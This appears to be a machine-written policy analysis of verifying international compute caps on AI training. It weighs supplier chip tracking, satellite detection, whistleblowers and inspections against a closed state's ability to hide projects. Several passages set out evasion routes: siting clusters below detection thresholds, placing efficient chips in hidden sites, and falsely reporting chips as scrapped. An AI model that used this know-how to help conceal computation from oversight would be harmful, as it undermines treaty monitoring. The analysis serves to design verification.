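# Does democratic control of the AI chip supply chain offset closed states' ability to hide AI projects?

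## The argument and the chips it rests on

Verification, in arms control, means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit the development of advanced AI, and each needs a way for governments to verify that the others comply. This is harder when a government controls its country's press and courts, but it may be easier if that government has to buy its equipment abroad.

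Suppose two states agree to cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI model. The open state has a free press and public courts. The closed state has neither, so its officials can break the agreement with less risk that a reporter, a lawsuit or an unhappy engineer will expose them. But the closed state does not make its own advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large models. It buys them from companies in the open state and its allies, and those companies have records of what they sold. Can the sellers' knowledge offset the closed state's greater ability to hide a violation?

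A closed state's concealment advantage is that a breach there is less likely to be discovered than the same breach in an open state with the same inspection rights. The supplier states, whose firms make advanced AI chips and their key inputs, are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Supplier-based verification means checking compliance through what those firms know, record or build into their products.

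Writers on the subject usually have the United States and China in mind. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how each government would verify that the other was following a bilateral agreement. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a similar case in which both governments must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. He makes the case conditional on both sides valuing warning of the other's progress more than a secret lead, since a state that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the race would have no reason to sign.

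### Why the agreements limit computing power

A large AI model consists of billions of numerical parameters, and training adjusts them through a vast number of arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). The total number of these operations measures the size of a training run. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, though the relationship is loose.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that favours halting the race to superhuman AI. The drafters acknowledge in their commentary that they would prefer to limit capability. But nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, they point out, so they count operations instead.

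Computing power also has practical advantages as a target for controls. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists five: frontier AI requires it, large installations are easy to spot, governments can withhold it, engineers can measure it, and few companies produce it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that controls on computing hardware are easier to verify than controls on data and algorithms, because hardware is physical and the other two are information.

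AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* compares computing power to uranium, which nuclear inspectors track, but warns that the comparison has limits. One is that inspectors can measure how close a uranium sample is to weapons grade, while a chip bears no physical mark of how its owner uses it. Daley observes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Knowing how many chips a state has, and where, therefore shows whether it has hidden machines but not what its declared machines are doing. Harack and colleagues think outsiders cannot reliably learn the latter without the state's cooperation. Supplier-based verification thus mainly addresses the problem of hidden machines.

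### The parts of an AI chip and who makes them

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 is an assembly of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply data fast enough to keep it running. Both sit on a connecting layer called the interposer, and joining them is called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version CoWoS, and virtually all high-end AI chips use it.

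A fab, the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, prints the circuits of the logic die with ultraviolet light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest features, which the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) method can approach only with repeated exposures. According to the research organisation Epoch AI's methodology for estimating chip components, one wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final testing take about eight more. Packaging cannot begin until the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has arrived. Every leading AI chip therefore passes through a stage at which one firm holds both its logic die and its HBM, which makes that stage a natural place to count chips.

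| Step | Main firms | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other fab tools (deposition, etching, inspection) | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | United States |
| | Tokyo Electron | Japan |
| Fabrication of logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
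| | Micron | United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

Several of these steps depend on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce AI agreements, counts one maker of EUV machines and three of HBM, and finds no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield. The usual figure for TSMC's share of fabrication is 90%, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board applies to the world's most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI notes that analysts' 90% may include an older generation of chips, so it models a range of 85 to 95% for the newest generations. The difference hardly affects the argument, because TSMC's main rivals at that level, Samsung and Intel, are also based in supplier states.

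The same firms occupy the same chokepoints, but the number of chips to track grew nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's compilation of industry reports, TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the start of that period and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end, with 90,000 to 110,000 expected by the end of 2026.

Chipmaking machines and chips also create different kinds of dependence. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on the MIRI draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues for restricting sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. An AI chip has a useful life of a few years, after which the buyer must buy a replacement, whereas a fab produces chips for many years. A state might therefore join the treaty, build up an industry with imported machines and then withdraw.

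### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that suppliers can offset secrecy runs as follows.

1. Closed states can hide breaches of an AI agreement more easily than open states can.
2. A serious breach needs a large number of AI chips.
3. Those chips depend on firms in the supplier states.
4. Suppliers can establish where the chips are.
5. Too few chips come from anywhere else to support a serious breach.

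Therefore much of the burden of verification moves from inspectors inside the closed state to suppliers outside it, and the concealment advantage shrinks.

These premises come from different works with different purposes, and the support for them is uneven. The claim about closed states is much older than AI. *The politics of verification* (1985), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recounts decades of disputes in which the United States demanded inspections and the Soviet Union regarded monitoring without disarmament as espionage. In one compilation of proposals, 20 of 22 American ones included intrusive monitoring, compared with six of nine Soviet ones. This is evidence of what each government asked for rather than of how easily each could cheat. SIPRI also quotes a former head of the CIA who doubted that Lockheed would welcome visits from Soviet colonels,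 and notes that both sides made proposals they knew the other would reject.

Recent work on AI treaties mostly treats distrust as mutual. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how the two countries would check each other's enforcement. The claim that closed states can hide AI projects more easily therefore needs its own evidence, which the literature on chips does not supply.

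Nearly all the proposals assume that a serious breach takes many chips. Scher and colleagues call verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them. Harack and colleagues deliberately plan for worse conditions, assuming that developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computation required. Scattering makes a project much harder to find by searching for buildings, but it affects a count of chips much less, because a scattered run needs at least as many chips as a concentrated one. Better algorithms do weaken the assumption, because a breach could then take fewer chips.

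Koopmanschap and Barten again give the fullest statement of the dependence on supplier states and the lack of other sources. They argue that a secret fab could not produce frontier AI chips today because such a plant is too large and complex to build unnoticed, and they expect this to hold for some years. There are so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers that governments could, in the worst case, stop production altogether. The MIRI draft similarly halts production at any plant where monitoring is not feasible.

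A secret fab is only part of the worry, because Chinese firms such as Huawei already make some AI chips openly. The danger from these chips depends on how many go unmonitored, not on their share of the world's supply. Scher and colleagues make the same point about old chips. A country that imported 95% of its chips could still make enough at home for a breach if its total were large and the breach needed few chips.

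The premise that suppliers can locate the chips has the most hopeful advocates, but the evidence for it is also the most conditional. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification work recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, many of which train no AI, because bottlenecks in the chip supply chain make it easier to secure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that a secret AI data centre would become much less likely if the major powers began tracking every AI chip. This suggestion appears in a list of research questions, so it should be read as a conjecture.

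Koopmanschap and Barten offer a better reason for optimism. They compare how well enforcement methods work as the amount of computing power that matters gets smaller. Searches for hidden facilities eventually fail, because a small data centre looks like any other building. Tracking chips from the fab onwards does not have this limit, because it follows each chip and does not depend on identifying buildings. If they are right, suppliers provide the information that inspections and satellite imagery stop providing first. However, they assess only technical feasibility. They set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and they assume that governments carry out the tracking properly.

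*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods in a way that helps explain why this should work against a closed state in particular. Satellites and similar national means need little or no access, inspections need the permission of the suspected state, and the remaining methods depend on rules about advanced hardware. A closed state has the most control over inspections, since its officials decide where inspectors can go, and the least over sales records in California or a packaging line in Taiwan. But it largely controls what happens to a chip after it arrives, so the premise that chips can be located has to cover each chip's whole life, including chips that left the factory before any agreement existed.

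### How many chips make a breach

The premises about numbers are too vague to test until someone specifies how many chips a serious breach would take. For nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The AI equivalent is the smallest amount of hidden computing power that would allow a serious breach. No agency has set this threshold, but it is simple to calculate once a cap on training is given.

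Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues define the unit as 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in training. They chose speed as the measure because they consider it the most relevant single property of a chip, though memory matters too, and their draft also sets a memory limit. No chip works at full speed throughout a training run, since it spends part of the time waiting for data. Suppose that it achieves 40% of its peak. Then the number of operations is

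chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × seconds.

Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. A run of 10²⁷ operations on 100,000 H100s takes about 290 days.

The draft agreements disagree about the cap by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten collect the strict limits, above which training is forbidden outright. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in a 2025 proposal for a "pause button", choose 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, both choose 10²⁷. At 40% of peak speed, the caps translate into chips like this:

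| Strict cap (operations) | Proposal | H100s to reach it in 30 days | H100s to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | about 1,000 | about 80 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | about 10,000 | about 800 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | about 1,000,000 | about 80,000 |

The figures are sensitive to the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed, and that the chips run at 50% of peak, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. Under these assumptions, about 3,900 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in a month. A longer run would need fewer chips, but somebody would have more time in which they might notice it.

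A table like this also shows how accurate suppliers' records would have to be. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. If each counted as one H100, a month-long breach of the 10²⁷ cap would take about one chip in 20, and a fairly rough inventory might reveal the gap. A month-long breach of the 10²⁴ cap would take about one in 20,000. An inventory of millions of privately held chips is unlikely to be that exact without checks on individual chips. Satellite searches begin to miss data centres with fewer than about 10,000 chips, the number in the middle case.

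Some proposals limit the speed of a cluster as well as the total size of a training run, and the speed limit can be the stricter rule. Miotti and colleagues forbid clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second, or roughly 10,000 H100s at peak. A cluster of that size would need about eight years to reach their cap of 10²⁷ operations. Under such an agreement, the significant quantity might reasonably be the roughly 10,000 chips in a forbidden cluster rather than the million in the table. Scher and colleagues set a much lower threshold, requiring states to place any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. On their assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

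They deliberately set the cap low because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and because a cap with some margin will last longer as algorithms improve. It is slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. They estimated that between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded the cap.

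Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that, as algorithms improve, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that can be trained in a month on 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 370 in three. In a little over four years, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve what one of 10²⁷ achieves today. Progress may also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was worth about two years of progress. The number of missing chips that an agreement could tolerate would therefore shrink every year after it began, unless the parties lowered the cap or slowed algorithmic progress.

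Scher and colleagues would try to slow algorithmic progress by banning research that advances AI capabilities. They propose to verify the ban through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They find it somewhat reassuring that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. But chip and equipment makers' records don't show who is working on a new algorithm. The ban would depend on people being free to talk, and a closed state's advantage ought to be largest there. How long counting chips remains useful depends on how well the ban works.

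## What a closed state can hide and an open one cannot

The concealment advantage is the chance that somebody discovers a given breach in an open state minus the chance of the same discovery in a closed one. If both chances are high, or both are low, the advantage is small, however secretive the closed state is in other ways.

Two kinds of sign can reveal a hidden data centre. Physical signs include its heat, its demand for electricity and the building itself, which a foreign satellite can photograph without anyone's permission. A government can disguise these signs but cannot abolish them by decree, and an open government can disguise them just as well. Other signs exist only because people are free to produce them: building permits, company filings, news reports, lawsuits and the testimony of employees. Open and closed states differ in these. If the two kinds of sign worked independently,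 the relation would be

concealment advantage = (1 − p) × (q_open − q_closed),

where p is the chance that physical signs reveal the site, and q is the chance that people and documents do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people and documents would reveal a project 80% of the time in an open state and 20% of the time in a closed one. If satellites find 95% of such sites anyway, the advantage is 3 percentage points. If they find 20%, it is 48 points. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how well physical detection works, and that varies with the size of the site.

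### What shows from outside

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to grow with the number of chips. From how this equipment changes with size, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A building of about 2,000 square metres can house that many chips, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. In an American survey, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

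Their evidence that satellites can detect data centres above 10 MW comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so we can't tell from this test where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also do not give the classifier's false-alarm rate. In a nationwide search of a million buildings, a rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 10,000 buildings.

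The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, rates ordinary satellite photographs as good for following construction at a known site but poor for discovering data centres. Even very large halls may look too generic to identify. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres relies on a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation to recognise them. But substations in China are often indoors, and Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of chips, has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

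Other physical detection methods have similar problems. A utility would notice a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents drawing 10 MW day and night, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw heavy power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A state can also generate the power off the grid, and its utilities are unlikely to help foreign analysts. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the site's own network. Seismic and acoustic sensors might pick up underground fans and compressors, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are only useful for checking a site that is already suspected.

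All this assumes that the state is not trying to hide the site. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal and consider the whole range very uncertain. Members of the AI Futures Project modelled covert projects for a policy scenario called Plan A. In *additional research for plan a*, they acknowledge that many of them had different intuitions on the subject and that they remain substantially uncertain.

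*Verification methods for international AI agreements* is more hopeful about infrared images, because heat is hard to mask even when the building is hidden. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal images of data centres to future research, though it notes that a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can resolve details of about 3.5 metres. Even a sharp thermal image would show only that a site is hot, and if a cluster were beside a steelworks, the steelworks could explain the heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that a large undersea training cluster would be costly to build and maintain, and that underground or disguised sites on land are more likely.

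A declared data centre may be a better hiding place than any of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions the possibility that hidden rooms could house an undeclared cluster. Satellites would be little help in finding one. Epoch AI infers a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units, and expects its estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 170 MW, that range is about 120 to 240 MW. The power drawn by ten thousand extra chips would fall within that margin of error. An inspector who could walk through the building and count racks would have a much better chance of finding them.

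### How efficiency moves the limit

Detection depends on a site's power and cooling, and the amount of computing that fits below the detectable level keeps growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. These rates imply that computing capacity per megawatt doubles about every 23 months, so a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today would hold about 20,000 in two years. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the site's effective computing would grow about 18-fold over the same two years.

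Chips in use at the same time also differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes one in Nebraska that runs on Google's own chips. The following figures are each data centre's estimated computing power divided by the estimated electrical power for its computing equipment.

| Site and date | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents per MW | Power needed for 10,000 |
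|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | about 480 | 21 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 MW | about 400 | 25 MW |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | about 840 | 12 MW |
| Google Omaha, third quarter of 2028 (projected) | 904,000 | 395 MW | about 2,300 | 4 MW |

These figures are estimates derived from other estimates, and each site contains a mixture of older and newer chips, but the difference is large. With the mixture that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, a state could fit 10,000 H100-equivalents into a site well below 10 MW, in the range where Clymer's classifier failed. With the mixture at Horinger, the same computing power would need a site more than twice the size of the smallest that satellites reliably detect. A closed state that wanted to hide a project would therefore do best to put its most efficient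 chips, which for China are mostly foreign designs, in the secret site and its domestic chips in the declared sites.

### The signs that openness adds

Epoch AI relies heavily on what people disclose publicly to find data centres for its database. Its researchers begin with company announcements, news, social media posts and older lists. They learned of some Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, from the New York Times, then searched satellite images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Permits add details that the images don't show. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the number of generators, the owner and the building plans.

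The Mississippi case also shows that the formula above understates the concealment advantage. The formula uses the same chance of physical detection for both kinds of state, but in practice analysts learn from news reports which county to photograph. A closed state that suppresses those reports also makes satellites less useful.

A dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good example of how openness helps outsiders detect activity at a data centre. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. Photographs from a light aircraft, taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, showed 35 in the spring of 2025. Residents complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and satellite images in October showed 12. Besides visible turbines, the discovery required a public permit to compare with the photographs,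 a pilot who could legally fly over the site, and campaigners who could publish what they found. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can close its airspace to such flights.

Companies can make false claims in open states too, and satellite images can help correct them under either kind of government. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found large stretches of bare ground in an image from the same month and unfinished steelwork in August, though it allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The Federation counts the Emirates among less transparent countries, but secrecy there did little to hide the site's progress once analysts knew where to look.

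Outsiders know a good deal about Horinger even though it is in China, which makes it a more awkward case for the premise. Epoch AI dates the clearing of the land to October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the opening of the first building to June 2025. Its information about the chips comes from company disclosures, and its completion date for another building, September 2026, comes from a local government announcement. But nobody was trying to hide Horinger. A covert project could skip the ceremony, and local officials who announce buildings the government is proud of can also keep quiet when told to.

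The number of Chinese sites missing from public lists does not measure Chinese secrecy either. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities housing 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. By September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 44% of global AI computing capacity, across 86 sites, and by 3 December 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The measures differ slightly, but much of such a large increase must come from additional effort. Most of the sites are in the United States, where the researchers started. The unlocated capacity probably includes many ordinary data centres, some of them too small or obscure to attract reporters, and nobody can say how much of it is deliberately hidden.

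Of the sources that can reveal a hidden AI project, employees are the hardest for a closed state to replicate, and also the easiest for it to frighten. Scher and colleagues note that even a secret data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might talk. They consider whistleblowers most valuable for international verification, because foreign inspectors cannot otherwise learn what insiders know. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective.

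*Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups whistleblowers with satellites as verification methods that don't need the suspected state's approval. This grouping is correct in law but misleading in practice. The paper's precedent is an American programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds shared $83 million. An employee in a closed state could perhaps collect a reward abroad, but she would have to leave first, and her relatives might have to stay. The paper recognises that a determined government could physically or digitally cut employees off from the verifying authority, and suggests regular in-person interviews as a remedy. These would help only if employees believed that what they told a foreigner would not reach their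 own security service.

Scher and colleagues give another reason for optimism. Governments will probably sign a strict agreement only if fear of AI is widespread, and in that case some of the people working on a secret project will be afraid of it too. That fear does seem to be a motive to leak. It would make leaks more likely in both open and closed states, but leakers would still be treated differently in each.

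### Secret programmes under both kinds of government

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence that a closed state can hide a large project. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded the work it forbade. Much of that work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty provided for no routine inspections. American analysts had satellite photographs of suspicious plants, but a factory that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines.

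In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The United States raised the matter publicly in 1980 but could not prove its case. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Doctors, bereaved families and local reporters had the evidence a decade before Pasechnik defected, and in an open state some of them would very likely have made it public.

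Democracies have also concealed large projects. The Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak and spent about $2 billion, and most Americans first heard of it when the atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Censors asked newspapers not to mention atomic research. When Senator Harry Truman's committee began to inquire about one of the plants, the Secretary of War persuaded him to stop.

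The secrecy around the Manhattan Project lasted only three years, during a world war, with a public that mostly approved of secrecy. It also failed against the Soviet Union, the foreign government that most wanted to know about the project. Soviet intelligence had informants inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. In 1942 another physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that the research had become secret, and warned Stalin. He could notice this only because Western physicists had regularly published their work, so a state whose scientists have never published much would not reveal a secret project in this way.

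In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. The project began in 1997, in peacetime and under the same treaty. American officials maintained that the work was defensive and legal, and it was tiny compared with the Soviet program, Biopreparat. The newspaper exposed it about four years after it began, whereas it took a defector, and 14 years from the treaty's entry into force, to learn the extent of Biopreparat.

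The comparison supports the premise, but the sample is biased because historians can compare only the secrets that came out. A programme that an open state hid successfully would be missing from the record. For AI, the relevant comparison is also with a secret government project, which an open state can give classified budgets, cleared staff and a site on a military base. Much of the paperwork that revealed xAI's turbines would then never become public. This reduces the difference between open and closed states, but elections, a free press and the freedom to change jobs make it hard to eliminate.

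### Why a state may refuse to let inspectors look

Inspections could uncover what people in a closed state are afraid to disclose, but they rarely reveal only what they are meant to. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman make this problem central to their explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Each state needs to see enough of the other's military activity to be confident that it is complying with an agreement, but what it sees may also help it to attack or outcompete the other. If the monitoring needed to confirm compliance reveals enough to endanger the inspected state, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides, and they go on arming even though both would prefer a limit.

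Coe and Vaynman test the idea on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Their account suggests that the Soviet Union may have refused inspections without intending to cheat, since a government with secret weaknesses has reason to keep inspectors out even if it means to comply.

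Inspecting data centres raises the same problem. An inspector who counts chips may also learn where to aim a missile or a cyberattack, how the network is laid out, and how far ahead or behind the host is. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* predicts that some states will see such visits as threats to privacy and sovereignty, and that states will accept them more readily if they trust each other more or fear AI more.

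Harack and colleagues try to escape the trade-off by making verification reveal less. In one of their schemes, special-purpose devices inside each data centre record evidence about its work. A separate data centre, which both sides have checked, runs the necessary tests on that evidence and discloses only the results. They think such a system could be ready within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It would help with declared data centres and might well make states more willing to declare them, but hidden data centres would not have the devices.

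Checking that a country has no hidden sites is more intrusive than inspecting declared ones, because inspectors must be able to choose which buildings to enter. The most likely places for a covert cluster include military bases, tunnels and defence factories, which a state has the most reason to keep closed. Under equal inspection rights, a closed state would reveal something new on each visit, while an open state has already published much of what inspectors would see. If the two sides agree only to inspections that the more reluctant one will accept, inspections will be weak in both countries, and detection will depend more on journalists and whistleblowers, whom only the open state has.

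### Where the advantage is greatest

Nobody has measured the concealment advantage, but the formula at the start of the section suggests how it varies with the size of a site. It should be small for very large sites, which satellites can find anywhere, and for tiny ones, which employ so few people that even an open state could keep them secret. In the table, the column on physical signs follows Koopmanschap and Barten, and the final column is an inference from their findings and the historical cases.

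| Size of the hidden site (H100-equivalents) | Physical signs | Concealment advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | Small |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Mostly detectable if undisguised, uncertain if disguised | Large if the disguise works |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Increasingly like those of ordinary buildings | Large, but falling as fewer people need to know |
| About 100 | Those of a shipping container with air conditioning | Small, since either state could hide it |

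A difference of tens of percentage points in the middle rows would fit the history, but a handful of programmes is too few to establish a figure. The boundaries are also approximate and will move towards larger amounts of computing power as chips become more efficient.

The middle rows cover most of the breaches that the draft agreements are meant to prevent. Exceeding a cap of 10²⁷ operations in a year takes about 80,000 H100s, and a state that spread them over ten sites would have only 8,000 at each, below the size that satellites reliably find. Exceeding a cap of 10²⁴ in a month takes about 1,000. At these sizes a closed state has a real advantage in avoiding physical detection, and finding the chips that satellites miss would depend on suppliers' records.

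## How suppliers can track and locate the chips they sell

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should track chips rather than search for data centres. They report that fewer than 20 factories fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, about 500 of them with more than 10 MW of capacity. A state could also split a training run across sites too small for satellites to find reliably. Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to cheat could easily afford this, even if it made the run 30% more expensive.

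Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that more than 80% of data centres' power went to work other than AI. Inspectors who toured every data centre would therefore mostly see machines not used for AI, including some on classified government networks.

These arguments show that searching for buildings is a poor method, but they don't establish that tracking chips works well. A manufacturer can count chips as they leave its plant without the buyer's help. Once the buyer has them, the count stays accurate only if someone can keep checking it.

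### A registry from factory to scrapyard

A chip registry records each AI chip's identity, owner and location from manufacture to disposal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, and that manufacturers add a physical identifier to each chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes keeping the record until the chip is destroyed.

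*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a stricter version for a treaty. Each member would declare to an international organisation the locations, specifications and identifiers of its cutting-edge AI chips, and the machines that make such chips. Chips suited to data centres would be allowed only in production plants, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. A large group of these chips anywhere else would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to show what anyone had used them for.

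The registry depends on reliably matching each entry to its chip, and anyone can peel off a label and stick it on something else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests engraving an identifier during fabrication, or adding a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output identifies the chip because it depends on tiny random variations from manufacture.

Sales records also become less complete as chips move away from the factory. Some customers buy Nvidia's chips from Nvidia itself, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Under American law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells a chip, unless they know that the reseller means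 to divert it. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip's paperwork through this network. They would trace a random sample instead, but they consider even that a weak check, because people can forge documents and hide behind shell companies.

A country could also hide chips by falsely reporting them as scrapped, a gap that is easier to overlook. At an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia chips, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a country with a million AI chips would scrap 4,500 annually, and an official could probably report 5,500 without arousing suspicion. Within a month, the extra 1,000 chips could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations. A registry therefore needs evidence of sale and evidence of destruction, such as the dead chip itself.

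Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry of AI chips' owners and locations in less than a year. Starting it would be the hard part, because millions of chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally. Governments would have to rely on owners' own reports, manufacturers' sales records and intelligence. Even a complete registry would show only who last reported having each chip.

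### Visits, surprise requests and sworn statements

Inspectors do not need to see every chip to find out whether many are missing. If a share f of the registered chips has gone, and inspectors ask to see n chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For a country with a million registered chips, this gives the following sample sizes:

| Chips missing | Share of the million | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
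|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 80,000 | 8% | about 36 |

The missing quantities are roughly those that would break caps of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations in a month and 10²⁷ in a year. Random checks therefore work well against the larger breaches and are laborious but possible against the smallest. The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a substitute. It also doesn't cover chips that never entered the registry, because inspectors cannot draw their numbers. One missing chip may have an innocent explanation, so inspectors would want to find several missing before they accused anyone.

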